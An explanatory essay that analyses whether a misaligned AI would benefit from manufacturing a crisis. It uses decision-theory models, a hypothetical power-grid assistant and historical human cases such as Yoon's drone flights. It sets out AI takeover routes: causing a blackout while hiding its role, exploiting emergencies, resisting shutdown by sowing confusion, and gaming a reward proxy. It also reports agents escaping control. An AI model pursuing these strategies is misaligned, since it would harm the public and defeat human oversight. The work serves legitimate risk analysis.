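# Whether a misaligned AI would gain by manufacturing a crisis

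## What manufacturing a crisis means and why its usefulness to an AI is disputed

In discussions of AI risk, a manufactured crisis is a real emergency that an AI system deliberately causes in order to gain from how people respond. It stands to gain authority over machines, money or decisions that nobody would have given it in ordinary times. An AI with harmful goals may never have good reason to try this, because causing an emergency, escaping suspicion and steering the response are all hard, and an AI that could manage them might have an easier way to power.

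The idea that an AI might manufacture a crisis is part of a wider worry about AI takeover. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI do what people intend. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance of this at roughly 50% over three years if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he put the risk over the coming year closer to 10% than 1%. Those figures cover takeover by any route. A manufactured crisis is one of many routes, and an unusual one because people hand over power instead of losing it in a fight.

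### Misaligned and influence-seeking systems

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI published that February, describes two ways this can happen by accident. Developers may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and the system then pursues the stand-in. Or the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

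Suppose a company that runs a regional power grid uses an AI assistant to forecast demand, recommend which power stations to run and draft warnings for the control-room engineers, who make the decisions. The company trained the assistant to keep the number of recorded outages low, and it came to pursue a low number in the record rather than fewer actual outages. Most of the time nobody could tell the difference, because the usual way to keep the number low is to prevent outages. But engineers can raise the number by overruling a recommendation or correcting the record, so the assistant would score better if it alone decided which stations to run and what to record.

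Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, used the term "influence-seeking" for patterns that try to expand their own influence. His first examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Influence here includes money, equipment and permissions as well as sway over people's opinions. His concern about machine learning is that training tries out a huge number of policies (rules for choosing what to do) and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. A high score is therefore no evidence about whether the developers have ended up with a policy that seeks influence.

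Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking. He saw reason to worry because many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training makes small changes to policies that already succeed, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to earn a good score. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default.

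Words like "goal" and "pursue" describe what a system's behaviour tends towards and do not imply consciousness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines even deception only by a system's outputs and the false beliefs they produce in others.

### Manufactured, exploited and falsely reported crises

Suppose the grid assistant's behaviour does tend towards more authority, and the company's emergency rules let the engineers give it direct control of the grid when events move too fast for people. The assistant could gain that control through an emergency in quite different ways.

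In a manufactured crisis, the assistant causes a real blackout. Homes and hospitals lose power, and every instrument shows the outage. The company switches to automatic control to restore power, and the assistant keeps some of that control afterwards. The assistant has to hide only that it caused the blackout.

In an exploited crisis, the AI takes advantage of an emergency it did not cause. For example, when an ice storm brings down power lines, the assistant recommends that the engineers hand over control, perhaps for much longer than the repairs take. An investigation would attribute the blackout to the storm. Someone might later question the recommendation, but it could pass for helpful advice.

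In a falsely reported crisis, nothing is wrong with the grid, but the assistant reports that a failure is about to spread across the region and that only automatic control can stop it. The assistant has done no damage, but to be believed, its report has to withstand checks against substation meters, readings from neighbouring grids and what people can see for themselves.

The distinction matters because each case requires different abilities. A false report requires deception but no power to do damage, and people will probably not believe it for long. To manufacture a crisis, an AI needs the power to do damage and a false account of the cause that holds up through an inquiry, which may take months. An AI that exploits somebody else's disaster needs much less, but it has to wait for one to happen.

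Real cases could blur these distinctions. A false alarm can set off a real emergency if people panic, and an AI can make a small natural fault worse. A harder case to classify is an assistant that foresees a fault and deliberately withholds its warning. It has not caused the resulting blackout in the ordinary sense, but a warning would have prevented it. It seems best to count this as manufacturing, since the assistant then has its own part in the blackout to hide.

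Whether a crisis counts as manufactured depends on the AI's part in causing it, not on whether anybody planned it. Saboteurs attacked the power grid in Germany around the start of September 2026, according to Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026). If an AI system had used the aftermath of such an attack to gain control, the crisis would have been exploited rather than manufactured, however carefully the saboteurs had planned the attack. A catastrophe that comes from AI is not always manufactured either. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how separate harms, such as disinformation and growing concentration of wealth and power, could make one another worse until they amount to a catastrophe. This could happen without any system causing harm in order to benefit from the response.

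### Where the idea comes from

Accounts of AI takeover have included emergencies for some years. In *What failure looks like*, influence-seeking systems start out useful and apparently harmless. They earn money for their owners and give reasonable policy advice, so people consult them more. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources when people try to shut it down. People fix these failures as they arise, and if they do it well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, these systems have more to gain from influence after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate with existing institutions.

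Christiano expected the collapse to come in a period of "heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail in response to the shock, which makes the disturbance larger. More systems then face conditions unlike any in their training and fail too, and frightened people add failures of their own.

In this account, no AI causes the emergency, whether it is a war or a storm. Nobody grants the systems new authority because of it, since they already run the machinery when they stop behaving as intended. The essay therefore describes an exploited crisis at most, and some of what goes wrong may be malfunction rather than strategy. Christiano also warned that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. That warning applies at least as strongly to a plan in which an AI must first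 cause the emergency and then win authority from it.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) imagined a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A single system that turned against people would lose, because the others would oppose it or raise the alarm, but if nearly all of them turned at once, they would probably win. So each system does best by behaving well while it expects the others to do so, and by turning against people once it expects the others to, as in a human coup. An outside shock could cause the systems to switch from behaving well to turning against people. His example was a war, which makes it harder for people to detect problems and intervene, and gives cover for strange behaviour.

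In the talk these shocks are "exogenous", meaning they come from outside. But the same reasoning suggests that if a shock would tip the balance, an AI able to produce one has a motive to do so.

A version from informal online discussion includes that step. A rogue AI creates or worsens a crisis by spreading disinformation, altering data or inflaming social divisions, then offers itself as the only solution. The crisis might even be the threat of rogue AI. People who believe they have no time overlook the danger of giving the system more autonomy, and it uses the opportunity to escape its restrictions. This version does not distinguish real emergencies from invented ones. It also does not address whether the AI would gain from the plan, which depends on what it would lose if investigators traced the crisis back to it and what else such a capable system could do with its time.

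By November 2026 Christiano himself was describing something closer to a manufactured crisis. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's scenario, in which a government takes dramatic action to shut AI down. The AI responds by creating confusion, so that "a person on the street" cannot tell whether AI caused the problem or whether a government or a technology company is abusing AI. It might also recruit human allies and play off people with conflicting goals. Here the AI is no longer just waiting for a bad moment, and it benefits from doubt about who caused what. Still, it is trying to fend off a shutdown, and the scenario does not depend on anyone giving it new authority.

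### The redundancy argument

The main objection to the idea that an AI would gain by manufacturing a crisis is that an AI capable of doing so would not need to. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, hints at this objection. It argues that an AI could take power in a country through human proxies, backing several and dropping those who make no progress. The AI could destabilize a stable society, or spend years failing until an opportunity came, and new technology would supply plenty of crises anyway. Yet the essay does not predict that events will go this way, because there are probably "far quicker paths". It presents the political route as a minimum case, which must be possible because human dictators have done it.

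Spelled out in full, the redundancy argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To gain power from a manufactured crisis, an AI must predict how institutions will respond, conceal its part in the cause and carry out a plan over a long period.
2. An AI with these abilities could seize power directly, that is, take control by force, hacking or technical superiority, without needing people to grant it authority.
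3. For an AI that could seize power directly, doing so would be the better choice (in the language of decision theory, it would dominate the crisis plan).

Manufacturing a crisis would help only an AI within a narrow range of capability, strong enough to cause one but too weak to seize power directly.

The premises, read strictly, allow no exception. The narrow range exists only if premise 2 holds approximately, with the two sets of abilities arriving close together but not at the same moment. How long AI systems would stay in that range depends on the pace of progress. Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. At that speed, AI systems might be in the range for only months.

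The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support to the first two premises. Its list of abilities that could let AI systems escape human control includes predicting people's beliefs and motives, deceiving them, evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. These are nearly the same abilities as in premise 1, which makes premise 2 tempting, although the list concerns loss of control in general and not crises. The list also includes the ability to make and maintain copies of oneself, and experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough. What an AI can do also depends on its access. An assistant in a grid control room can affect systems that a more capable AI elsewhere cannot reach, but the ability to cause a blackout falls far short of the ability to keep control of a country.

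The opposing view is that an AI's abilities need not improve together, so a system might be good at predicting officials and hiding what it has done but still unable to take and keep power by force. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that an AI faces more complicated trade-offs when takeover is not easy. Authority that people give willingly might then serve it better than power taken by force.

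No AI is known to have caused an emergency to gain power. The closest incidents in the news look different. In July 2026 OpenAI said that a system trained to probe for digital vulnerabilities had broken free of human control and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). According to Kervin's *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (2026), the aim was to cheat on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Machine describes thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, that used an obscure German wiki to pass messages, which is unsettling but not an attempt to gain authority in an emergency. The evidence on whether manufacturing a crisis would benefit an AI is therefore indirect. It comes from the history of people who have tried it, from tests and incidents that show how well AI systems predict, conceal and plan, and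 from reasoning about what would best serve a given goal.

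## What it takes for a strategy to be feasible or dominated

According to the redundancy argument, an AI that could seize power directly would do better that way than by manufacturing a crisis. "Do better" can mean several things, and the argument is far more convincing on some readings than on others.

### Dominance and expected value

A strategy is feasible for an AI if the AI has a non-negligible chance of carrying it out with the abilities it has. Whether a feasible strategy is worth choosing depends on what else the AI could do.

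One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a better result whatever happens outside the chooser's control. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) model humans and AIs as two players in a game. Each side either attacks, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals. If both attack, each gets 1,000 units of value. If neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Attacking strictly dominates ignoring for the AIs, because they get 1,000 instead of nothing if the humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the humans don't. The same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and end up worse off than if neither had, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

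Weak dominance is slightly less demanding. The dominant strategy must never do worse than the other and must do better in at least one state. It is still a strict condition, because it fails if the strategy does worse in even one state. Suppose that in some state of the world, the power company would hand the grid assistant control during a blackout, but an engineer would cut the assistant off if it tried to take control by force. Then direct seizure does not dominate the crisis plan, however unlikely that state may be.

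A strategy is worse in expectation than another if the values of its possible results, weighted by how likely they are, add up to less. This is a much weaker criticism than being dominated. A lottery ticket usually costs more than its expected winnings, so buying one is usually worse in expectation than keeping the money. But keeping the money doesn't dominate buying the ticket, because the ticket might win.

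People who call the crisis plan "dominated" usually mean that it is worse in expectation than some alternative for an AI at a given level of capability. Capability matters because it determines which strategies are available to the AI. A much stronger system would do better by seizing power, but that doesn't give a weaker one a reason to try.

Formal work also uses "dominant" loosely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that either takes over at once, losing some utility in the process, or complies and runs a fixed risk of shutdown in every period. The paper concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI without strong alignment would confront people "as a dominant policy". But this conclusion rests on a comparison of expected values. If people happened to leave the AI running for long enough, complying would turn out better,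 because the AI would have avoided the loss from a takeover.

### The four options

A misaligned AI in a position to cause a crisis has four broad options. It can comply, which for the grid assistant means doing its job, letting engineers overrule it and perhaps being replaced by a newer system. It can wait for a crisis it did not cause and exploit it. It can manufacture a crisis. Or it can seize power directly, for instance by locking the engineers out of the grid and resisting attempts to retake it.

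Until an emergency happens, an AI that is waiting for one looks just like an AI that is complying. Waiting also leaves the other options open, so its value depends on whether the AI's prospects improve or worsen with time.

Manufacturing a crisis and seizing power both risk exposure, after which people would presumably shut the AI down or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein define an AI attack as any strategy that might stop humans from pursuing their goals, so they would count both as attacks. Their model therefore bears on whether an AI would attack people, but doesn't settle how.

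### When seeking power is rational for an AI

Joe Carlsmith's account of AI incentives helps more with the choice among methods. In an essay from a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith describes an AI as going rogue when it seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended, and lists the conditions that must hold before it would. The AI must make plans and act on them, stick to a plan long enough to finish it, and consider rogue plans in the first place. It must also care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to get the power and then use it. An AI with a coding task due in ten minutes might benefit from extra computing power, but it wouldn't have time to hack into anything to get it.

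The crisis plan does badly on this last condition because the emergency, the inquiry and the struggle to keep authority afterwards could take months. An AI that cares only about what happens this week would gain nothing from such a plan, though it might conceivably gain from a quick seizure of power.

An AI that meets all these conditions still needs an incentive. Carlsmith simplifies its decision to a choice between its best rogue option and its best non-rogue option. The comparison depends on the chance of success and on four attitudes:

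- satisfaction, or how good the best non-rogue option is by the AI's own standards;
- ambition, or how much it values the power it would gain;
- inhibition, or how strongly it disprefers what it would have to do along the way;
- failure aversion, or how strongly it disprefers trying and failing.

Carlsmith describes an employee who is considering hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would then have to live abroad under another name. Whether the theft makes sense for her depends on how much she likes her job, how much she would value $10 million as a fugitive, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

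In this scheme the crisis plan matters only if it is the AI's best rogue option. Inhibition might make it the best if training left the AI with a strong aversion to breaking into computer systems and only a mild one to misleading people. But inhibition seems at least as likely to count against the plan, since manufacturing a crisis involves doing serious harm and then lying about it for a long time. Failure aversion favors the plan more clearly, because a failed seizure is conspicuous, while people may never learn that the AI was behind a crisis that came to nothing.

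Most of these complications disappear if the AI could take over the world very easily and by many different routes, as much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes. It could then ignore the risk of failure and choose a route that avoided its inhibitions, so even a slight preference for having taken over would be enough. Without that assumption, the usefulness of power isn't enough to show that the AI would try to take over. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* objected that if a difference in values were reason enough to take over by force, people would have tried it far more often. The reply pointed to the premise that takeover would be very easy, and few people have ever been in that position.

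### A worked example

The example that follows is invented, and none of its numbers is an estimate. Suppose that lasting control is worth 1 by the AI's own goals and that exposure is worth 0. Complying is worth *s*, which lies somewhere in between. For a manufactured crisis to succeed, four things have to go right:

1. Institutions respond as the AI predicted (chance 0.6).
2. Nobody identifies the AI as the cause (0.5).
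3. The new authority goes to the AI, and not to a general, a regulator or a rival system (0.4).
4. The AI keeps that authority after the emergency ends (0.5).

Multiplying the four gives a success rate of 0.06. Carlsmith used the same method in a 2021 report. According to the summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, the report multiplied the probabilities of several enabling steps and estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

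The chance of exposure is 0.5, on the assumption that investigators are equally likely to catch the AI whether or not the rest of the plan works. In the remaining 0.44 of cases the plan fails quietly. The AI gains nothing that lasts, but nobody suspects it, and it goes back to a life worth *s*. So:

value of manufacturing = (0.06 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) + (0.44 × *s*) = 0.06 + 0.44*s*

This is greater than *s* only if *s* is below 0.06/0.56, or about 0.107. An AI that gets at least 11% as much from complying as from lasting control does better by not manufacturing a crisis.

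Suppose also that direct seizure has a 0.02 chance of success and otherwise leads to exposure. Seizure is then worth 0.02, less than the crisis plan at any value of *s*. This AI falls within the narrow range that the redundancy argument allows for, but its gain is tiny. When *s* is 0.1, manufacturing a crisis is worth 0.104.

For a stronger AI, each of the four links might have a 90% chance of holding, and direct seizure might have an 80% chance of succeeding. Its crisis plan would succeed about 66% of the time, lead to exposure 10% of the time and fail quietly the other 24%.

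| | Weaker AI, *s* = 0.1 | Weaker AI, *s* = 0.5 | Stronger AI, *s* = 0.1 | Stronger AI, *s* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Manufacture a crisis | **0.104** | 0.28 | 0.68 | **0.83** |
| Seize power directly | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.80** | 0.80 |

With *s* at 0.1, the stronger AI behaves as the redundancy argument predicts. Seizure is worth 0.80 and the crisis about 0.68. The crisis requires four links to hold, and although each is reliable, the chance that all four hold is considerably lower.

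Yet seizure doesn't dominate the crisis plan here, even weakly. Seizure fails in 20% of states and the crisis leads to exposure in only 10%, so in at least 10% of states the AI would lose everything by seizing power but keep at least *s* by manufacturing a crisis.

The last column is a bigger problem for the redundancy argument. When *s* is above about 0.59, the crisis plan has a higher expected value than seizure, because a quiet failure returns the AI to a position worth having. The plan also beats compliance until *s* reaches about 0.87. A strong AI that is fairly well off but would still rather be in charge might therefore prefer the crisis plan. To rule this out, the redundancy argument needs a further premise about how little complying is worth to the AI, which the usual version lacks.

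### What complying is worth and what fighting costs

Saklakov's model gives one way to think about *s*. Suppose the AI receives a fixed reward in every period and values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down each period, complying is worth about 50 periods' reward. Permanent control from the next period onward is worth 99, minus what the AI loses by taking over. On the scale of the worked example, *s* is about 0.5.

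Saklakov interprets this gap as a strong incentive to confront people, but the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a takeover can fail, and failure means shutdown, even an attempt with no other drawback needs a success rate of about 51% to be worthwhile. The weaker AI should then comply. The stronger AI should seize power, but at that value of *s* seizure is worth only slightly more to it than a crisis (0.80 versus 0.78).

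People could also make complying more attractive. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for damages. In their model, each exchange between humans and AIs is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges peaceful trade has yielded more than the 5,000 units that an unanswered attack would bring. Attacking then no longer dominates, but mutual attack remains an equilibrium because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well.

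This result depends on the AI being patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if the AI valued each exchange at 99% of the previous one, an endless series would be worth only 300, far short of 5,000. The discount factor would have to exceed 0.9994 per exchange. An AI that trades thousands of times a day could be that patient, but the result does require it. Salib and Goldstein do say that some of their conclusions are sensitive to the payoffs they assume.

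An AI's attitude to risk also matters. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose that value grows with the square root of resources. An AI that controlled 4% of what it could control would then be at *s* = 0.2, well above the 0.107 at which the weaker AI stops finding a crisis worthwhile. So a modest payment might keep it peaceful. Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, accepts that this won't work on AIs that are nearly certain to win.

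The worked example also assumes that power is equally valuable however the AI gets it, which is doubtful. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies a standard model of war in which fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If one side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, its expected share is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it prefers war only if it currently has less than that. The same correction can be applied to the stronger AI, with *s* at 0.1. If a direct seizure ruined 15% of what the AI wanted to control, the value of that seizure would fall from 0.80 to 0.68, the same as the crisis plan. Crises do damage too, so the comparison depends on which route does more.

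Scoring both outcomes as 1 is a simplification, because the two kinds of power may not be comparable. Emergency control of a grid comes with laws, staff and public acceptance, while control by force comes with fewer restrictions and more enemies. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing a good deal about its final goals.

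In Goldstein's model, there is always some division of the resources that both sides prefer to war, so war happens only if something prevents a deal. The sides may disagree about who would win, or may not trust each other to keep their word. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually bad between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may grow suddenly. A manufactured crisis doesn't fit this model well, because it works only while people don't realise they are in a conflict, and until then there are no negotiations to break down.

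Salib and Goldstein focus on AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but can't count on winning. They consider this range very wide and expect such systems to predominate in the short and medium term. This is compatible with the claim that manufacturing a crisis is useful only within a narrow range, because their range covers all cases in which any kind of attack is a gamble, and a crisis could be the best gamble in only a small part of it.

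### Testing the four-link model

Multiplying 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 gives the right overall chance only if success at each link is independent of success at the others. In practice they probably share causes. Suppose a government is equally likely to be careless, with chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, or careful, with chances of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Each link has the same average as before, but the overall chance of success is now about 0.20 instead of 0.06. The AI should then attempt a crisis whenever *s* is below about 0.29. If it can tell which kind of government it faces and acts only against careless ones, the threshold rises to about 0.67, so knowing when to try could help an AI more than getting better at any single link.

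Strengthening one link can also weaken another. A crisis severe enough to make a government hand over authority is likely to bring a more thorough investigation. If greater severity doubled the chance that the AI received authority, from 0.4 to 0.8, and halved its chance of escaping identification, from 0.5 to 0.25, the overall success rate would stay at 0.06. But the chance of exposure would rise to 0.75, and the threshold for *s* would fall to about 0.074.

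The example gives the AI a single move and holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to a model of this kind, in which each player gets one turn and can only "attack" or "surrender". The objection also applies to manufactured crises, where allowing more moves could hurt or help the AI. People who expected such a plan could put time limits on emergency powers or investigate every grant of authority to an AI, which would weaken several links at once. But an AI whose plan failed quietly could try something else.

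Small trials are one such possibility. The grid assistant might learn from a brief outage how quickly the engineers hand over control and who investigates. It would learn little about how a national government behaves in a disaster, and each trial would leave evidence. If every trial carried a 10% risk of exposure, an AI that ran five would have only a 59% chance of reaching its main attempt undetected.

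Repeating the full plan makes more difference, at least in theory. Suppose an AI tries again after every quiet failure, with the same odds each time. The weaker AI would eventually succeed about 10.7% of the time, which equals the old threshold for *s*, so the chance to retry gives it no new reason to start. The stronger AI would eventually succeed about 87% of the time, compared with 80% from direct seizure.

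Instead of repeating the crisis, the AI could manufacture one and, if that failed quietly, try to seize power directly. Its chance of success would be 0.656 + (0.244 × 0.8), or about 0.85. Seizing power directly from the start has a 0.8 chance, so even an AI this strong would do better to begin with a crisis. But if the failed crisis put people on their guard and lowered the chance of a later seizure to below about 0.59, seizing power from the start would be better.

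A crisis could also be part of the seizure itself, as in Christiano's example of a war that gives AI systems cover, where nobody has to grant them authority. In the worked example, the weaker AI's last two links together hold with a chance of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If the confusion of a crisis raised its chance of seizing power from 0.02 to 0.2, it would have the same chance of ending up in control without being granted authority. It would take on more risk, because a failed seizure would expose it. But this AI would be using the crisis to seize power directly, whereas in the redundancy argument, using a crisis and seizing power directly are alternatives.

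## How people who manufactured crises have fared

The best-documented recent attempt to do what the worked example describes took place in South Korea. In October 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol sent military drones over Pyongyang, the North Korean capital. The judges who convicted him in June 2026 concluded that he wanted to provoke an attack and "manufacture a national crisis" that would justify martial law, according to The Standard's *South Korea's ex-president gets 30 years over North Korea drone incident*.

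### The drones over Pyongyang

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in wartime or a comparable national emergency. There was no such emergency in 2024, but President Yoon was in conflict with the National Assembly. The opposition Democratic Party held a majority there and often rejected government bills and impeached officials, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) describes.

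Prosecutors say the military sent more than ten drones north in October and November, according to JURIST's *South Korea prosecutors seek 30-year sentence for ex-president*. Investigators later found notes from those months on the phone of Yeo In-hyung, who headed military counterintelligence. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon, ex-military officials indicted for allegedly provoking North to justify martial law* quotes one in translation: "We must create instability or seize the opportunity when it arises." Yeo apparently considered both manufacturing a crisis and exploiting one that arose on its own.

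Yoon denies the charge. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the thousands of trash-carrying balloons North Korea had sent across the border earlier that year, according to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*. The balloons were real, and a government might well retaliate for them, but the trial judges found that the flights took place even when no balloons were coming and the threat had clearly weakened. Financial News' *Yoon Sentenced to 30 Years in First Trial Over 'Pyongyang Drone' Allegations* (2026) reports that the judges also pointed to a conversation in 2023, before the balloons, in which Yoon talked about emergency powers.

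The plan went wrong at the first of the four links in the worked example, that institutions respond as the planner predicted. North Korea publicly accused Seoul of flying drones over Pyongyang three times that October, and tensions rose sharply, but no clash followed. On Yoon's own side, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others kept objecting, but Defense Minister Kim Yong-hyun kept ordering the flights. The trial judges refused to count the lack of a North Korean attack in the defendants' favor, since the defendants had done nothing to prevent one.

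There had been no North Korean attack when Yoon declared martial law. In a televised address late on 3 December 2024, he instead accused liberal lawmakers of being "anti-state" forces and complained about impeachments and budget cuts. If North Korean shells had been landing, lawmakers might have hesitated and soldiers might have blocked them more firmly. Nobody can know, so the case is better evidence about the first link than about the fourth, keeping the authority afterwards.

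Yoon had little trouble with the third link, getting the authority, because the president could declare martial law. He kept that authority for about six hours before lawmakers, who had broken through a blockade of soldiers and police to vote against the declaration, forced the cabinet to lift it. The Assembly then impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

The second link, escaping identification, held longer than one might expect. North Korea blamed the right government at once, and one of the drones crashed near Pyongyang. But the accusation came from an enemy, the defense minister issued a vague denial, and the ministry would neither confirm nor deny it. Serious consequences came only after Yoon lost power. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, appointed a special counsel, as DW reports, and the counsel's team searched phones and questioned officers repeatedly to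 establish who had decided what. It charged Yoon in November 2025, about a year after the flights. If he had done nothing more after the drones failed to provoke an attack, the operation might have failed without serious consequences for him.

### The sentences

In June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years each for benefiting the enemy and abusing their power. Yeo received 15 years. Kim Yong-dae, who commanded the drone unit, received a suspended three-year term.

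On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Yoon's and Kim Yong-hyun's sentences to 23 years and Yeo's to ten. It held that benefiting the enemy requires actual harm to the country's military interests, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). 박 (2026) explains in HuffPost Korea's *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다* that the mere danger of a clash therefore no longer counted as harm, and that the judges were not convinced the defendants had meant to leak secrets such as flight paths. The judges also treated the drone order as one act that broke two laws, to be punished under the more serious one. Kim Yong-dae's suspended term fell to two and a half years.

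The appeal judges upheld the conviction for benefiting the enemy. In *尹锡悦涉“无人机事件”案二审被判有期徒刑23年*, 张 and 孙 (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the judges still found that the operation had damaged South Korea's military interests in several ways. The judges also agreed with the trial court about Yoon's purpose and called the attempt to provoke North Korea "highly reprehensible". As of that day, neither Yoon's lawyers nor the prosecutors had confirmed whether they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

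Yoon has received two other sentences. The Supreme Court upheld a seven-year term in July, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), and the appeal judges in the drone case took it into account. He is also appealing a life sentence for leading an insurrection. The district court based that conviction on his sending troops to shut down the Assembly. It refused to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself, because that might deter a president from commanding the army in a genuine emergency.

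### Four older cases

The Mukden incident of 1931 went much better for its planners. Officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded a railway in Manchuria, set off a small explosion beside the track on 18 September and blamed Chinese soldiers. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The army attacked anyway, took the city of Mukden by the next day and occupied most of Manchuria within about five months. The government in Tokyo failed to contain the fighting. In 1932 a League of Nations commission concluded that Japan's actions were not legitimate self-defense. Japan then left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945.

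The officers at Mukden already commanded the troops, so they didn't need anyone to give them authority. They needed an excuse that would hold up for a few days, and by the time the commission reported, the army controlled the territory. Because they seized power directly and used the crisis as cover, Mukden doesn't show that a planner can win power by having others grant it.

The staged attack at Gleiwitz may have changed very little. On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles took over a German radio station near the Polish border, broadcast a short message in Polish and left behind the body of a man they had killed. The next day Hitler cited border incidents to justify invading Poland, but he had already ordered the invasion. On 22 August he had told his generals that he would supply a pretext whether or not it was plausible. Britain and France were not persuaded and declared war on 3 September.

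Mukden and Gleiwitz are closer to falsely reported crises than to manufactured ones. The slight railway damage at Mukden and the brief broadcast at Gleiwitz were not emergencies until the armies moved. A false report can fail when people check it, but these reports only had to be believed until the fighting started.

Hitler gained a great deal at home from the Reichstag fire. The German parliament building burned on 27 February 1933, four weeks after he became chancellor. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist, inside the building, and he insisted that he had acted alone. The Nazis called the fire the start of a communist uprising. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties until 1945.

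Historians still dispute whether Nazis were involved in the fire, and many accept van der Lubbe's account that he acted alone. If he did, the biggest domestic gain in any of these cases came from a crisis that the Nazis exploited but did not manufacture. If Nazis set the fire, it is probably the strongest example of a manufactured crisis that worked. Either way, Hitler was already chancellor and had allies who could put the decree in front of the president within a day.

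In March 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, proposed Operation Northwoods, a plan to stage attacks and blame them on Cuba to justify an invasion. The Kennedy administration rejected the plan, and it was never carried out. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who had signed the proposal as chairman, left that post later that year for a NATO command. The public learned of the plan only in 1997.

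The refusal came from the Joint Chiefs' superiors, and it matters because the Chiefs, for all their power, could not start a war on their own. In Seoul, the president and the defense minister overrode objections from their subordinates.

### How often emergencies lead to lasting power

A handful of cases can't show how often emergencies benefit the people in charge. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. According to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, they combined yearly ratings of countries' democratic institutions with two sources on declared emergencies, and accounted for other factors such as economic development and inequality. A 2020 version of the study, *Autocratization by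 Decree*, puts the figure at 75%.

These are relative increases, so if a democracy had a 4% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year (an invented figure), an emergency would raise that chance to between 6% and 7%. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage.

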